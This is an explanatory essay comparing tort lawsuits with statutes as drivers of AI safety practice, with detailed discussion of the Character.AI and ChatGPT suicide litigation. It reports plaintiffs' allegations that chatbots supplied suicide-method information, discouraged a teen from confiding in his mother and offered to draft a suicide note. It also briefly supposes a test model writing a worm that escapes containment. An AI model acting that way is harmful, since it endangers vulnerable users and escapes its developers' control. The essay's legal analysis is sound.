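# Can Lawsuits Change Frontier AI Developers' Safety Practice Faster Than Statutes?

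## How lawsuits and statutes can change a developer's safety practice

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Careless driving that injures a pedestrian is a tort, and so is the sale of a faulty heater that burns down a house. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, although legislatures can change it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three purposes of tort law: compensating people for wrongful injuries, deterring conduct that may cause them, and punishing those responsible. Of these, deterrence matters most for AI safety.

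Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face their first large batch of tort suits, many from families who blame a chatbot for a suicide. Legislatures have also begun to pass statutes aimed at these companies, including the frontier AI laws that California and New York enacted in 2025. Lawsuits and statutes could each change a developer's safety practice, meaning what it does to prevent harm, from safeguards for users to the testing, security and containment of its strongest models. Which does so sooner depends on how and when each puts pressure on a company.

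### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care where they owed a duty of care. It is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove four elements:

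- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than the duty required.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated it.

A driver who looks at a phone, hits a pedestrian and breaks the pedestrian's leg meets all four elements of negligence. Drivers owe pedestrians reasonable care, looking at a phone while driving falls short of it, the pedestrian was injured, and the driver would have braked if he had been watching the road.

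Cases about AI are harder. The duty of care rarely covers purely financial loss or emotional distress, so if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan argues, existing negligence law may leave the customer with no one to sue. Victims can also fail to prove causation because they never learn the facts. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, where the victim may have no idea that AI was involved. When a user does the harm, the developer's liability depends largely on whether it could reasonably have expected that misuse, and state courts may well disagree about this, as they have about gun makers.

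Breach is the element that bears most directly on safety practice, because it settles how much care is enough. The classic test comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull, and it sank. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the attendant who should have noticed the leak had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand wrote that the barge's owner was liable if the burden of adequate precautions (B) was less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the loss (L). The court held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

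Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. The useful form of the test therefore compares the burden with the fall in probability that the precaution buys:

B < (P before − P after) × L

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $150 million harm from 3% to 1%. The two-point reduction saves an expected $3 million, which exceeds the cost, so a developer that omits the safeguard is negligent. If the safeguard cost $4 million, it would fail this test even though the expected harm without it is $4.5 million, because it would remove only $3 million of that harm.

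Real cases rarely offer such figures. Hand assigned none in the barge case and used the algebra only to clarify the idea. For a new AI model, the probabilities are largely expert guesswork. Courts instead rely on other evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and give similar weight to a failure to follow industry standards. Showing that a developer skipped a test all its competitors run is therefore a far simpler argument for a plaintiff than estimating the probability of harm.

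### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. The rule covers a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Courts could conceivably extend it to frontier AI development, but van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts are reluctant to add new activities.

In the standard economic model, strict liability and negligence lead a firm to take the same amount of care. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident and h for the harm, so the total cost to society is x + p(x)h. A strictly liable firm pays for every accident, so it bears this whole cost and chooses the x that minimizes it. If courts set the required standard of care at that x, a firm under the negligence rule chooses it too, because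 spending less would expose it to damages and spending more would bring no further benefit. In the example above, the total is $4.5 million without the safeguard and $3.5 million with it, so the developer installs it under either rule.

The developer bears the remaining $1.5 million of expected harm under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence, so negligence gives the developer too little reason to limit how often it runs the risk. Shavell adds that the same problem arises for any decision that courts have trouble fitting into a standard of care, such as decisions about research and development. Whether to train a still more powerful model is one of these decisions.

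Products liability, which makes sellers liable for defective products, mixes the two approaches. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law textbook chapter, reproduces the definitions of three kinds of defect that the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, adopted in 1998. An electric heater that leaves the factory with a loose wire has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its intended design, however careful the factory was. If every heater of that model tips over easily and can start a fire, and a wider base would have been a reasonable way to prevent this, the model has a design defect. If the heater is safe only when uncovered and the seller doesn't say so, it has a warning defect.

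Only manufacturing defects, such as the loose wire, carry strict liability in the full sense. For design and warnings, the plaintiff has to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable change would have reduced it, a test close to the Hand formula. Complaints about chatbots mostly concern design and warnings. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product, a question that *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major case to raise. Even if it does, products liability applies only to commercial sale or distribution, and Ramakrishnan points out that it would miss harm from a model that a company uses only internally or that thieves steal.

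### What a suit does before any verdict

Very few lawsuits reach a verdict. Federal district courts closed 355,243 civil cases in the 12 months to September 30, 2025, and only 1,462 of them, about 0.4%, ended during trial, according to the U.S. Courts' table *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated*. If lawsuits change companies, they must do so mostly before a verdict, and there are six main ways they can do this.

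Expected damages are the most obvious way lawsuits can change a developer's safety practice. Before anyone sues, a company can weigh how much it might have to pay and how likely that is. This incentive weakens when some harms never lead to a judgment. If only one in four does, a developer that omits the $2 million safeguard expects to pay a quarter of $4.5 million, or about $1.1 million, so omitting it is cheaper. Shavell proposes dividing the damages by the chance of liability, which here would mean an award of $600 million for a $150 million harm. Punitive damages, which are awarded beyond compensation to punish and deter, can provide some of that increase, although courts reserve them for egregious conduct. Increasing the award doesn't help when the company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay.

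A company pays legal costs even if it wins. Shavell cites estimates that the legal and other costs of the liability system come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. These costs give a defendant reason to settle and to remove whatever is generating new claims. The pressure is imprecise, though, because a weak claim can cost nearly as much to fight as a strong one. Costs also keep some good claims out of court. If suing would cost each victim more than they lost, nobody sues, even if a trivial precaution would have prevented all the losses.

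In the next stage, discovery, each side must hand over documents and testimony. Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, compares this to a government agency's power to demand a company's records. His leading example is a suit that Disney shareholders took to trial over a payment of about $140 million to a departing executive. Disney won, but its board and those of several competitors and peers still reformed their governance in response to what the documents had revealed. This suggests that a lawsuit can change companies' practices even when the defendant wins. The evidence is imperfect, because the suit concerned directors' duties rather than physical injury, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was pushing American boards towards reform in the same years.

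Discovery can also make safety practice worse by discouraging companies from investigating dangers, since a plaintiff may later use the records to prove that the company knew about them. Ramakrishnan considers this a basic defect of relying on liability for frontier AI, because the public depends heavily on developers to find and disclose new risks. He thinks redrafting the liability rules would not fix it, and concludes that there is an urgent need to regulate before harm occurs.

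Publicity does not depend on a ruling. A complaint is usually public from the day it is filed, so customers, investors and legislators can read its account of what the product did. Of the six ways to change practice, publicity is probably the quickest and the one whose effect is hardest to isolate, since newspapers may report the same story without a lawsuit.

A settlement can go further than a jury's award of money because it can include a promise to change the product. Without a settlement, a plaintiff could get that change only through an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that the prospect of long litigation can itself shape what companies do. Because so many claims settle, judges get fewer chances to say what reasonable care requires of an AI developer.

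Finally, insurance can turn an uncertain future judgment into an annual premium. Shavell shows that if the insurer can observe how careful the company is, a fair premium equals the expected harm. In the running example, the premium would fall from $4.5 million to $1.5 million once the safeguard is in place, so the developer would spend $2 million to save $3 million. An insurer that cannot observe care has no basis for such a discount. It may sell only partial cover or write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy.

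### What a statute does differently

A statute imposes its duties before anyone is harmed, and it binds every covered company from the same date. Officials can enforce it without finding an injured person or proving what caused the injury. A court judgment binds only the parties to the case, and other companies have to guess how far its reasoning applies to them.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation suits a given risk. Two of them tend to favour liability for AI. Developers know more about their own models than any agency does, and liability leaves the choice of precaution to them. Liability also costs little to administer until harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise every developer, including the careful ones. The other two are the chance that a company will escape suit and the chance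 that it could not pay in full. Both favour regulation, and both grow as the harm becomes larger and more obscure. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that many courts in many states are harder to lobby than one agency. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, treats this dispersion as a fault, because developers sell one product nationwide and judges and state officials may lack the expertise to set consistent rules for it.

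Lawsuits and statutes overlap in practice. Plaintiffs can cite a new safety statute as a standard, and a developer that complies with it can still be held liable, because compliance is by default only evidence of reasonable care. Some statutes work through lawsuits, such as California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which lets people sue over certain injuries. Congress can also displace state tort law (preemption). A change in safety practice that follows both a lawsuit and a bill may therefore be partly due to each.

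### What "faster" means

A lawsuit and a statute each have several clocks, and a comparison that uses only one from each can produce almost any answer. The relevant intervals are these:

| Route | Starting point | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Filing | The company's first change in practice |
| Lawsuit | Filing | The first ruling on whether the claims can proceed |
| Lawsuit | Filing | A verdict or settlement |
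| Statute | Introduction of the bill | Signature |
| Statute | Signature | Entry into force |
| Statute | Entry into force | Observed compliance |

The U.S. Courts reported that federal civil cases took a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial in the 12 months to June 30, 2026, compared with 6.9 months from filing to the end of a case by any route. They also reported that in the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, cases that ended during trial in the year to September 2025 had taken a median of 36.9 months. Mass litigation can be even slower, and one Florida district closed 148,428 cases that year at a median of 47.7 months. These figures are only a rough guide to AI lawsuits, because many of the suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, which the federal tables exclude.

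Fathom, an AI policy group, objects that AI will have changed so much by the time a case comes to trial that companies are unlikely to learn from the result what reasonable care now requires. This is a strong objection to relying on verdicts, because the wait is nearly three years. It doesn't apply to a change that a company makes a few weeks after filing, so the first interval in the table needs separate treatment.

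Timing alone does not show that a lawsuit or statute caused a change in practice. A company that adds parental controls two weeks after a lawsuit may have been building them for months, or may be responding to press coverage or a regulator. Quick compliance with a statute also shows little if the statute requires only what companies already do. Judging each case therefore requires knowing what changed in the company's practice, when it changed, and what else could explain the change.

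The answer may also differ between safeguards for users and safety practice on the strongest models. When a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, there is a grieving family, a record of the conversation and an identifiable company to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, in which researchers testing a powerful model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The victims might each lose too little to justify a suit, or might never trace the worm to its source. If the containment had held by luck, there would be no plaintiff, and perhaps no outsider would know what had happened. A statute can require testing and containment even when nobody can sue, provided that legislators know enough to describe these measures and officials can check that the company has complied.

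## Garcia v. Character Technologies: is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent ten months using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a Florida federal court on October 22, 2024. The defendants were the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired both men that August. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company.

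The defendants moved to dismiss in January 2025. On such a motion the judge assumes that the complaint's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling does not establish any facts about the app. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued her *Order* (2025) on May 21, 2025, seven months after Garcia sued. She let the claims for products liability, negligence, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment go forward, but rejected the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Garcia had not been present when the chatbots talked with her son.

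### Product, service or idea

Strict liability for defects applies only to products. Florida follows section 402A of the American Law Institute's older summary of tort law, which lists examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair but doesn't define "product". The institute's 1998 version defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

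Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. A service provider, such as an accountant, is normally liable only for carelessness. Courts also don't treat ideas as products. If the dye in a cookbook's cover poisons a reader, the book is a defective product, but a dangerous recipe inside it usually doesn't make it one. Conway cited a case in which a mother blamed a video game for her son's stabbing. The court in that case held that the game was not a product, because the alleged harm came from its expressive content.

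Courts disagree about whether apps are products. A California state judge found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state treated some features of social media platforms as products. Conway drew on a Florida case whose plaintiff was hit by a Lyft driver and said the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The trial court in that case held that the app was a product because the claim arose from the app's design, not from any idea it conveyed.

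Conway divided Garcia's allegations the same way. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms. She held that Character.AI is a product only so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, not from ideas or expressions within it. Ramakrishnan's summary of the ruling, that such chatbots are products, omits this limit.

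The limit is easy to apply to an age check, which operates before any conversation starts, but much harder to apply to the mannerisms. Garcia's examples included stuttering and "Uhm", which users encounter only as words in the chatbot's output. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design defects. Nearly any chatbot output can be traced to some design choice in this way, so a higher court might well have applied the limit more strictly.

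### Testing the design: an age check

Even if a court treats a chatbot as a product, the plaintiff still has to show that it was defective, and courts use different tests for this. For example, the alleged defect could be the lack of an age check that keeps under-18s out of open-ended conversation, one of the safeguards Garcia said were missing.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and over. A parent who saw that rating would hardly expect a 14-year-old to find sexual role-play in the app, so without an age check it would probably fail the test. The test helps plaintiffs because it needs no engineering evidence. A weakness is that expectations fall as a danger becomes well known. A parent who has read about several chatbot suicides expects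 less safety from the next app, so a design that failed in 2023 could pass unchanged in 2026.

Under the risk-utility test, as set out in the California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, the plaintiff must prove that the company made or sold the product, that she was harmed, and that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. If she does, the company loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the harm was, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design.

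Suppose an app without an age check leads to four serious injuries a year among minors, which a jury values at $10 million each. A check would cost $6 million a year, including revenue lost when adults leave rather than prove their age. If it prevents three injuries a year, it saves $30 million, and the design without it is defective. If teenagers evade it so easily that it prevents only one injury every two years, it saves $5 million a year and the company wins. A trial would therefore depend largely on how well age checks work.

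Many states require the plaintiff to specify a change that would have made the product safer, known as a reasonable alternative design. Age checks are easy to describe, and other online businesses already use them. A chatbot "less inclined to flatter" is a harder case because the plaintiff would need to show that different training would have produced a safer and still useful model, and the company holds most of the evidence for that. Ramakrishnan adds that developers discover a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, through training and do not design them. He argues that if the complaint is that a company tested too little before release, asking jurors about an "alternative design" is likely to confuse them. Under negligence, jurors can ask directly how much testing was reasonable.

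Failure to warn is a separate claim. Even without an age check, Character Technologies could have told parents that it did not verify ages and that characters might engage in sexual role-play. The plaintiff must show that such a warning would have prevented the injury. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's technology or read warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring her to allege this, and accepted the allegation that Garcia would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. Some courts go further and presume that people would have heeded an adequate warning. But a warning costs a company little, and the company can add one without removing the danger.

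A design claim also requires proof that the missing safeguard would have made a difference. Even with the safeguard, Setzer might have lied about his age or used an adult's account. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, for instance, the court allowed the factfinder to infer causation where a negligent act had raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and an accident of that kind followed.

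### Models that nobody sells

Products liability applies only to products that are commercially distributed, and Ramakrishnan gives several examples of harm it would not cover. A company might store a model so carelessly that an insider steals it, or lend a copy to an outside testing organization without checking who works there. It might also use an unreleased model as a sales agent on internet forums, where the model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother and the stranger attacks the brother.

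It is less clear whether products liability covers open release. If a company publishes a model's weights to gain a commercial advantage, a court might call that commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks products liability almost certainly does not apply without such a motive. Courts could extend the rule to cover those releases, but then a hobbyist who built a free app on the published model could also be liable, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution is liable for its defects. Open release also makes misuse harder to trace, since a company that keeps the model on its own servers can log what users do. Fear of liability can therefore push a developer towards open release, the riskier kind of release.

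Negligence can cover all these cases, because its duty of care does not depend on a sale. Conway's ruling on duty may therefore matter more for frontier safety than her ruling on products. Florida law generally imposes no duty to prevent a suicide unless the defendant has custody of the person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia conceded that the companies had no physical custody of her son. Conway relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it, if they are in a position to control it. She held that releasing the app to the public created such a risk. The same reasoning might extend to a company that runs a dangerous model internally, although Conway had no reason to consider this.

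### The claims against Google

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway allowed two theories against Google. Under one, the maker of a component is liable if it substantially participates in building the component into a product and the combination is defective. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was invented and first built at Google, and that the app could not have run without the specialised chips that Google supplied through its cloud service. Conway found these allegations sufficient.

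The other theory was aiding and abetting, which requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. In 2023, the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for ISIS's use of services open to everyone. Conway distinguished that case because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. To support the knowledge requirement, she pointed to allegations that Google's employees had researched the dangers of its own chatbot models, including the risk that users would read too much meaning into their text.

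Allowing these theories gives investors and cloud providers a reason to ask about a start-up's safeguards. But the reliance on Google's research may also discourage companies from investigating dangers, as Ramakrishnan warns. Garcia would have found it harder to allege that Google knew about the danger if Google had never studied it.

### The First Amendment defence

The defendants' most far-reaching argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. This argument could have ended the case, whereas Garcia could still have pursued negligence if she had lost on the product question. The defendants contended that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert those of its young male customers.

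Conway was "not prepared" to hold at this stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbots to video-game characters and social media, which both receive protection, but in her view they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove. Courthouse News reported that Conway had said the company's models are not speech, but she left the question open, and the defendants could have raised it again on a fuller record.

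The free-speech group FIRE thought her analysis too brief. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that she had overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake and the inherent expressiveness of language models, and warned that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise called the decision mistaken. These critics have a serious point, since a reader's interest in a text does not obviously depend on whether a person wrote it. Even if they are right, an age check would be easier to defend than a rule about what a character may say, although it also restricts who can receive the output.

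### What Character.AI changed for minors

The changes fall at these points in the case:

| Date | The lawsuit | Character.AI's practice | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | | Rating for ages 12 and over ends | |
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia files | Company announces guardrails for children and suicide-prevention resources | |
| Early 2025 | Defendants move to dismiss | | Legislators in seven states propose chatbot bills during the 2025 session |
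| May 21, 2025 | Most claims survive | | |
| September 2025 | | | Garcia testifies in the Senate; another family sues in Colorado |
| October 2025 | | Company bans teenagers from open-ended chat | California enacts its companion-chatbot law |
| January 7, 2026 | Parties announce a settlement | | |

The higher age rating came before the suit, so the filing cannot explain it. Whether the lawsuit prompted the guardrails is less clear. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, a news report on the ruling, dates their announcement to the day of filing. The company must have prepared them earlier, perhaps because it expected to be sued over a death eight months before, or perhaps for unrelated reasons. The lack of delay between the filing and the first announced change is therefore weak evidence that the lawsuit caused it.

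The ban on open-ended chat was much more substantial, because it removed the app's main use for an entire age group. It came a year after the complaint and five months after the ruling, according to the date in *Google, Character.AI Agree to Settle US Lawsuit Over Teen’s Suicide*. Conway had not ordered any change to the app, but her ruling left the company facing discovery and a possible trial over features such as the missing age check, so the suit is a plausible cause of the ban.

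By then the company was under pressure from several directions. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* also lists an antitrust inquiry into the company's licensing deal with Google. The center, which supported Garcia, credits cases like hers with spurring the state bills. If it is right, the litigation caused some of the pressure from legislators. Garcia's Senate testimony (2025) gives this connection some support, since she cited her complaint, the motion to dismiss and Conway's order. None of this shows whether the company would have imposed the ban without the suit.

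Federal Rule of Evidence 407 makes such changes easier during a case. A plaintiff cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, although she can use it to show that the improvement was feasible if the company disputes that. Character.AI could therefore ban teenagers from open-ended chat without giving Garcia proof of a defect.

### The settlement and the missing appeal

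A defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, the judge can permit an immediate appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if an answer might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies asked for permission, and FIRE supported the request. So did two digital-rights groups, CDT and EFF, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), but Judge Conway declined to consider the outside briefs. She refused the appeal on July 15, 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations.

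The companies and the founders then agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The agreement was only "in principle" when the parties announced it in January 2026, less than fifteen months after Garcia sued. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

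A settlement can pay a family years before a final judgment would, and it spares them the risk of losing on appeal. A promise to change the product was less necessary here because Character.AI had imposed its ban more than two months earlier. The companies avoid a jury's findings and an adverse ruling from a higher court. Other developers and families don't get a higher court's answer, and Conway's opinion binds no other judge. A decision by the regional federal appeals court would have bound every federal trial judge in Florida on the First Amendment question. Its answer on the product question would have been provisional, because the Florida Supreme Court has the last word on state tort law.

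The ruling can still influence lawyers. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that it would induce more suits, but cautioned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) counts seven suits in California state courts in 2025 alleging that OpenAI caused or contributed to users' suicides. That fits Goldman's prediction, but the deaths and the publicity around them could also explain the filings.

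In October 2026, seventeen months after Conway's ruling, OpenAI asked a federal court, also in Florida, to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one. The court could accept much of this without disagreeing with Conway, because factual answers look more like ideas than like defects in an app. The plaintiffs would do better to identify a missing safeguard, or to rely on negligence, which does not require a product. The First Amendment question is also being argued again, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow in the litigation is contesting that defence.

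## The ChatGPT self-harm cases and what OpenAI changed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, ten months after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies. The Raines' suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

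### The Raines' claims and OpenAI's answer

The family's lawyers, led by Jay Edelson, based the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) on Adam's chat logs, which his parents found on his devices after his death. The lawyers allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about his anxiety by late autumn. From January 2025, ChatGPT allegedly gave him information about methods of suicide, and it later advised him not to open up to his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. The lawyers also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age, and that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the last photograph he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk.

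The Raines brought seven claims. Four concern ChatGPT's design and the lack of warnings, under both strict liability and negligence. The others are wrongful death, a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, and a survival action, which lets an estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought. According to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*, the parents also asked for an injunction that would require age verification for all users, parental controls for minors, automatic termination of conversations about suicide or self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

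OpenAI answered on November 25, 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also cited its terms of service, which restrict use by people under 18 and provide that use is at the user's own risk. Edelson replied that OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it rushed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to market without full testing.

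The age restriction may hurt OpenAI's defence as much as it helps. If ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16, a jury could ask why OpenAI did nothing to enforce its own rule.

### From one suit to thirty-three

By mid-November 2025, seven more plaintiffs had sued OpenAI in California, and their lawyers asked the state's courts to put all eight cases before one judge. Five of the cases concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to the motion, as summarised in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

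Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed, on February 3, 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined twelve cases in a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5431, in which one judge handles the pretrial work for similar lawsuits.

The first effect was delay, because Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, and meanwhile barred discovery motions and further challenges to the complaints. OpenAI had already filed its own motion for a stay, which the order made unnecessary. The Raines had the oldest case, so they probably had the most to lose from waiting. In August 2026, almost a year after they sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still organising the plaintiffs' lawyers. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he appointed four lead counsel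 and a six-member steering committee, and warned them against disagreement and delay.

In July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman to expect 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the proceeding had 33 by December 1. Other plaintiffs have sued over different harms. In one suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

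Having one judge changes the defendant's risk even if the average outcome stays the same. Suppose OpenAI argues in all 33 cases that ChatGPT is a service, and the plaintiffs have a 40% chance of defeating that argument. If 33 judges decided independently, the product claims would survive in about 13 cases, and OpenAI would almost never lose the point in all of them. If one judge made the same ruling in every case, OpenAI would have a 60% chance of facing no product claims and a 40% chance of facing them in all 33. Having one judge is risky for plaintiffs too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Copyright Suit Consolidation Portends Consistency, Risk* (2025) points out that putting OpenAI's copyright cases before one judge gave plaintiffs fewer tries at finding an argument that works.

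Shared discovery favours the plaintiffs more clearly. If obtaining and analysing OpenAI's internal records cost $6.6 million, few families could justify the expense alone, but 33 plaintiffs splitting it equally would pay $200,000 each. OpenAI also benefits because its engineers testify once instead of 33 times, but a damaging document found in one case becomes available in all of them. The records could also help the plaintiffs prove that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that discovery and expert analysis may reveal which additional safeguards are feasible.

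A bellwether trial, an early trial of one case from the group, would then help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. If the cases were alike, a $10 million verdict would suggest that the other 32 were worth $320 million in total. But some plaintiffs lost a child and others survived a period of delusion, so the judge would probably need several trials before the verdicts were a useful guide.

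The coordination order discussed in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* did not address the merits. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on them in the coordinated cases, and there was no sign of a trial date or settlement. The parties still disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product. If that question reaches California's First District Court of Appeal, which Murphy designated to review the cases, a published decision would bind trial courts across the state. Garcia's case in Florida settled before an appellate court could decide a similar question.

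### Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide

If one of these cases reaches a jury, causation may be harder to prove than a defect. The family has to meet California's substantial-factor test and also overcome courts' traditional view that suicide is the person's own independent act, which breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court relaxed this rule for defendants who intended to cause serious mental distress. For ordinary negligence, it required proof that the defendant had caused a mental state in which the person could not control a suicidal impulse.

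OpenAI can also draw on *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man who had confided in them. Many users confide in ChatGPT, so it looks similar in some respects. The Raines' best answer is their allegation that ChatGPT supplied information that made Adam's attempt more dangerous and discouraged him from seeking help, which goes beyond failing to prevent a death.

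Someone's use of ChatGPT before a suicide is very weak evidence that it contributed. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in their petition for coordination that ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly American users in August 2025. At the national suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 a year, about 9,500 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence from the conversations.

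Both sides can use Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. He told it that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's argument about earlier risk factors. But an earlier vulnerability does not excuse a defendant who makes things worse, and the jury would have to decide whether he would have died when he did without ChatGPT's alleged conduct. The 100 referrals to help show that a safeguard was working, but they also suggest that OpenAI's software had detected the danger each time.

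The answer may depend on which missing safeguard the Raines emphasise. If ChatGPT had ended the conversations, Adam might have found the same information elsewhere. An alert to his parents is a stronger example, because he had written that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, and his mother did not know about his attempts.

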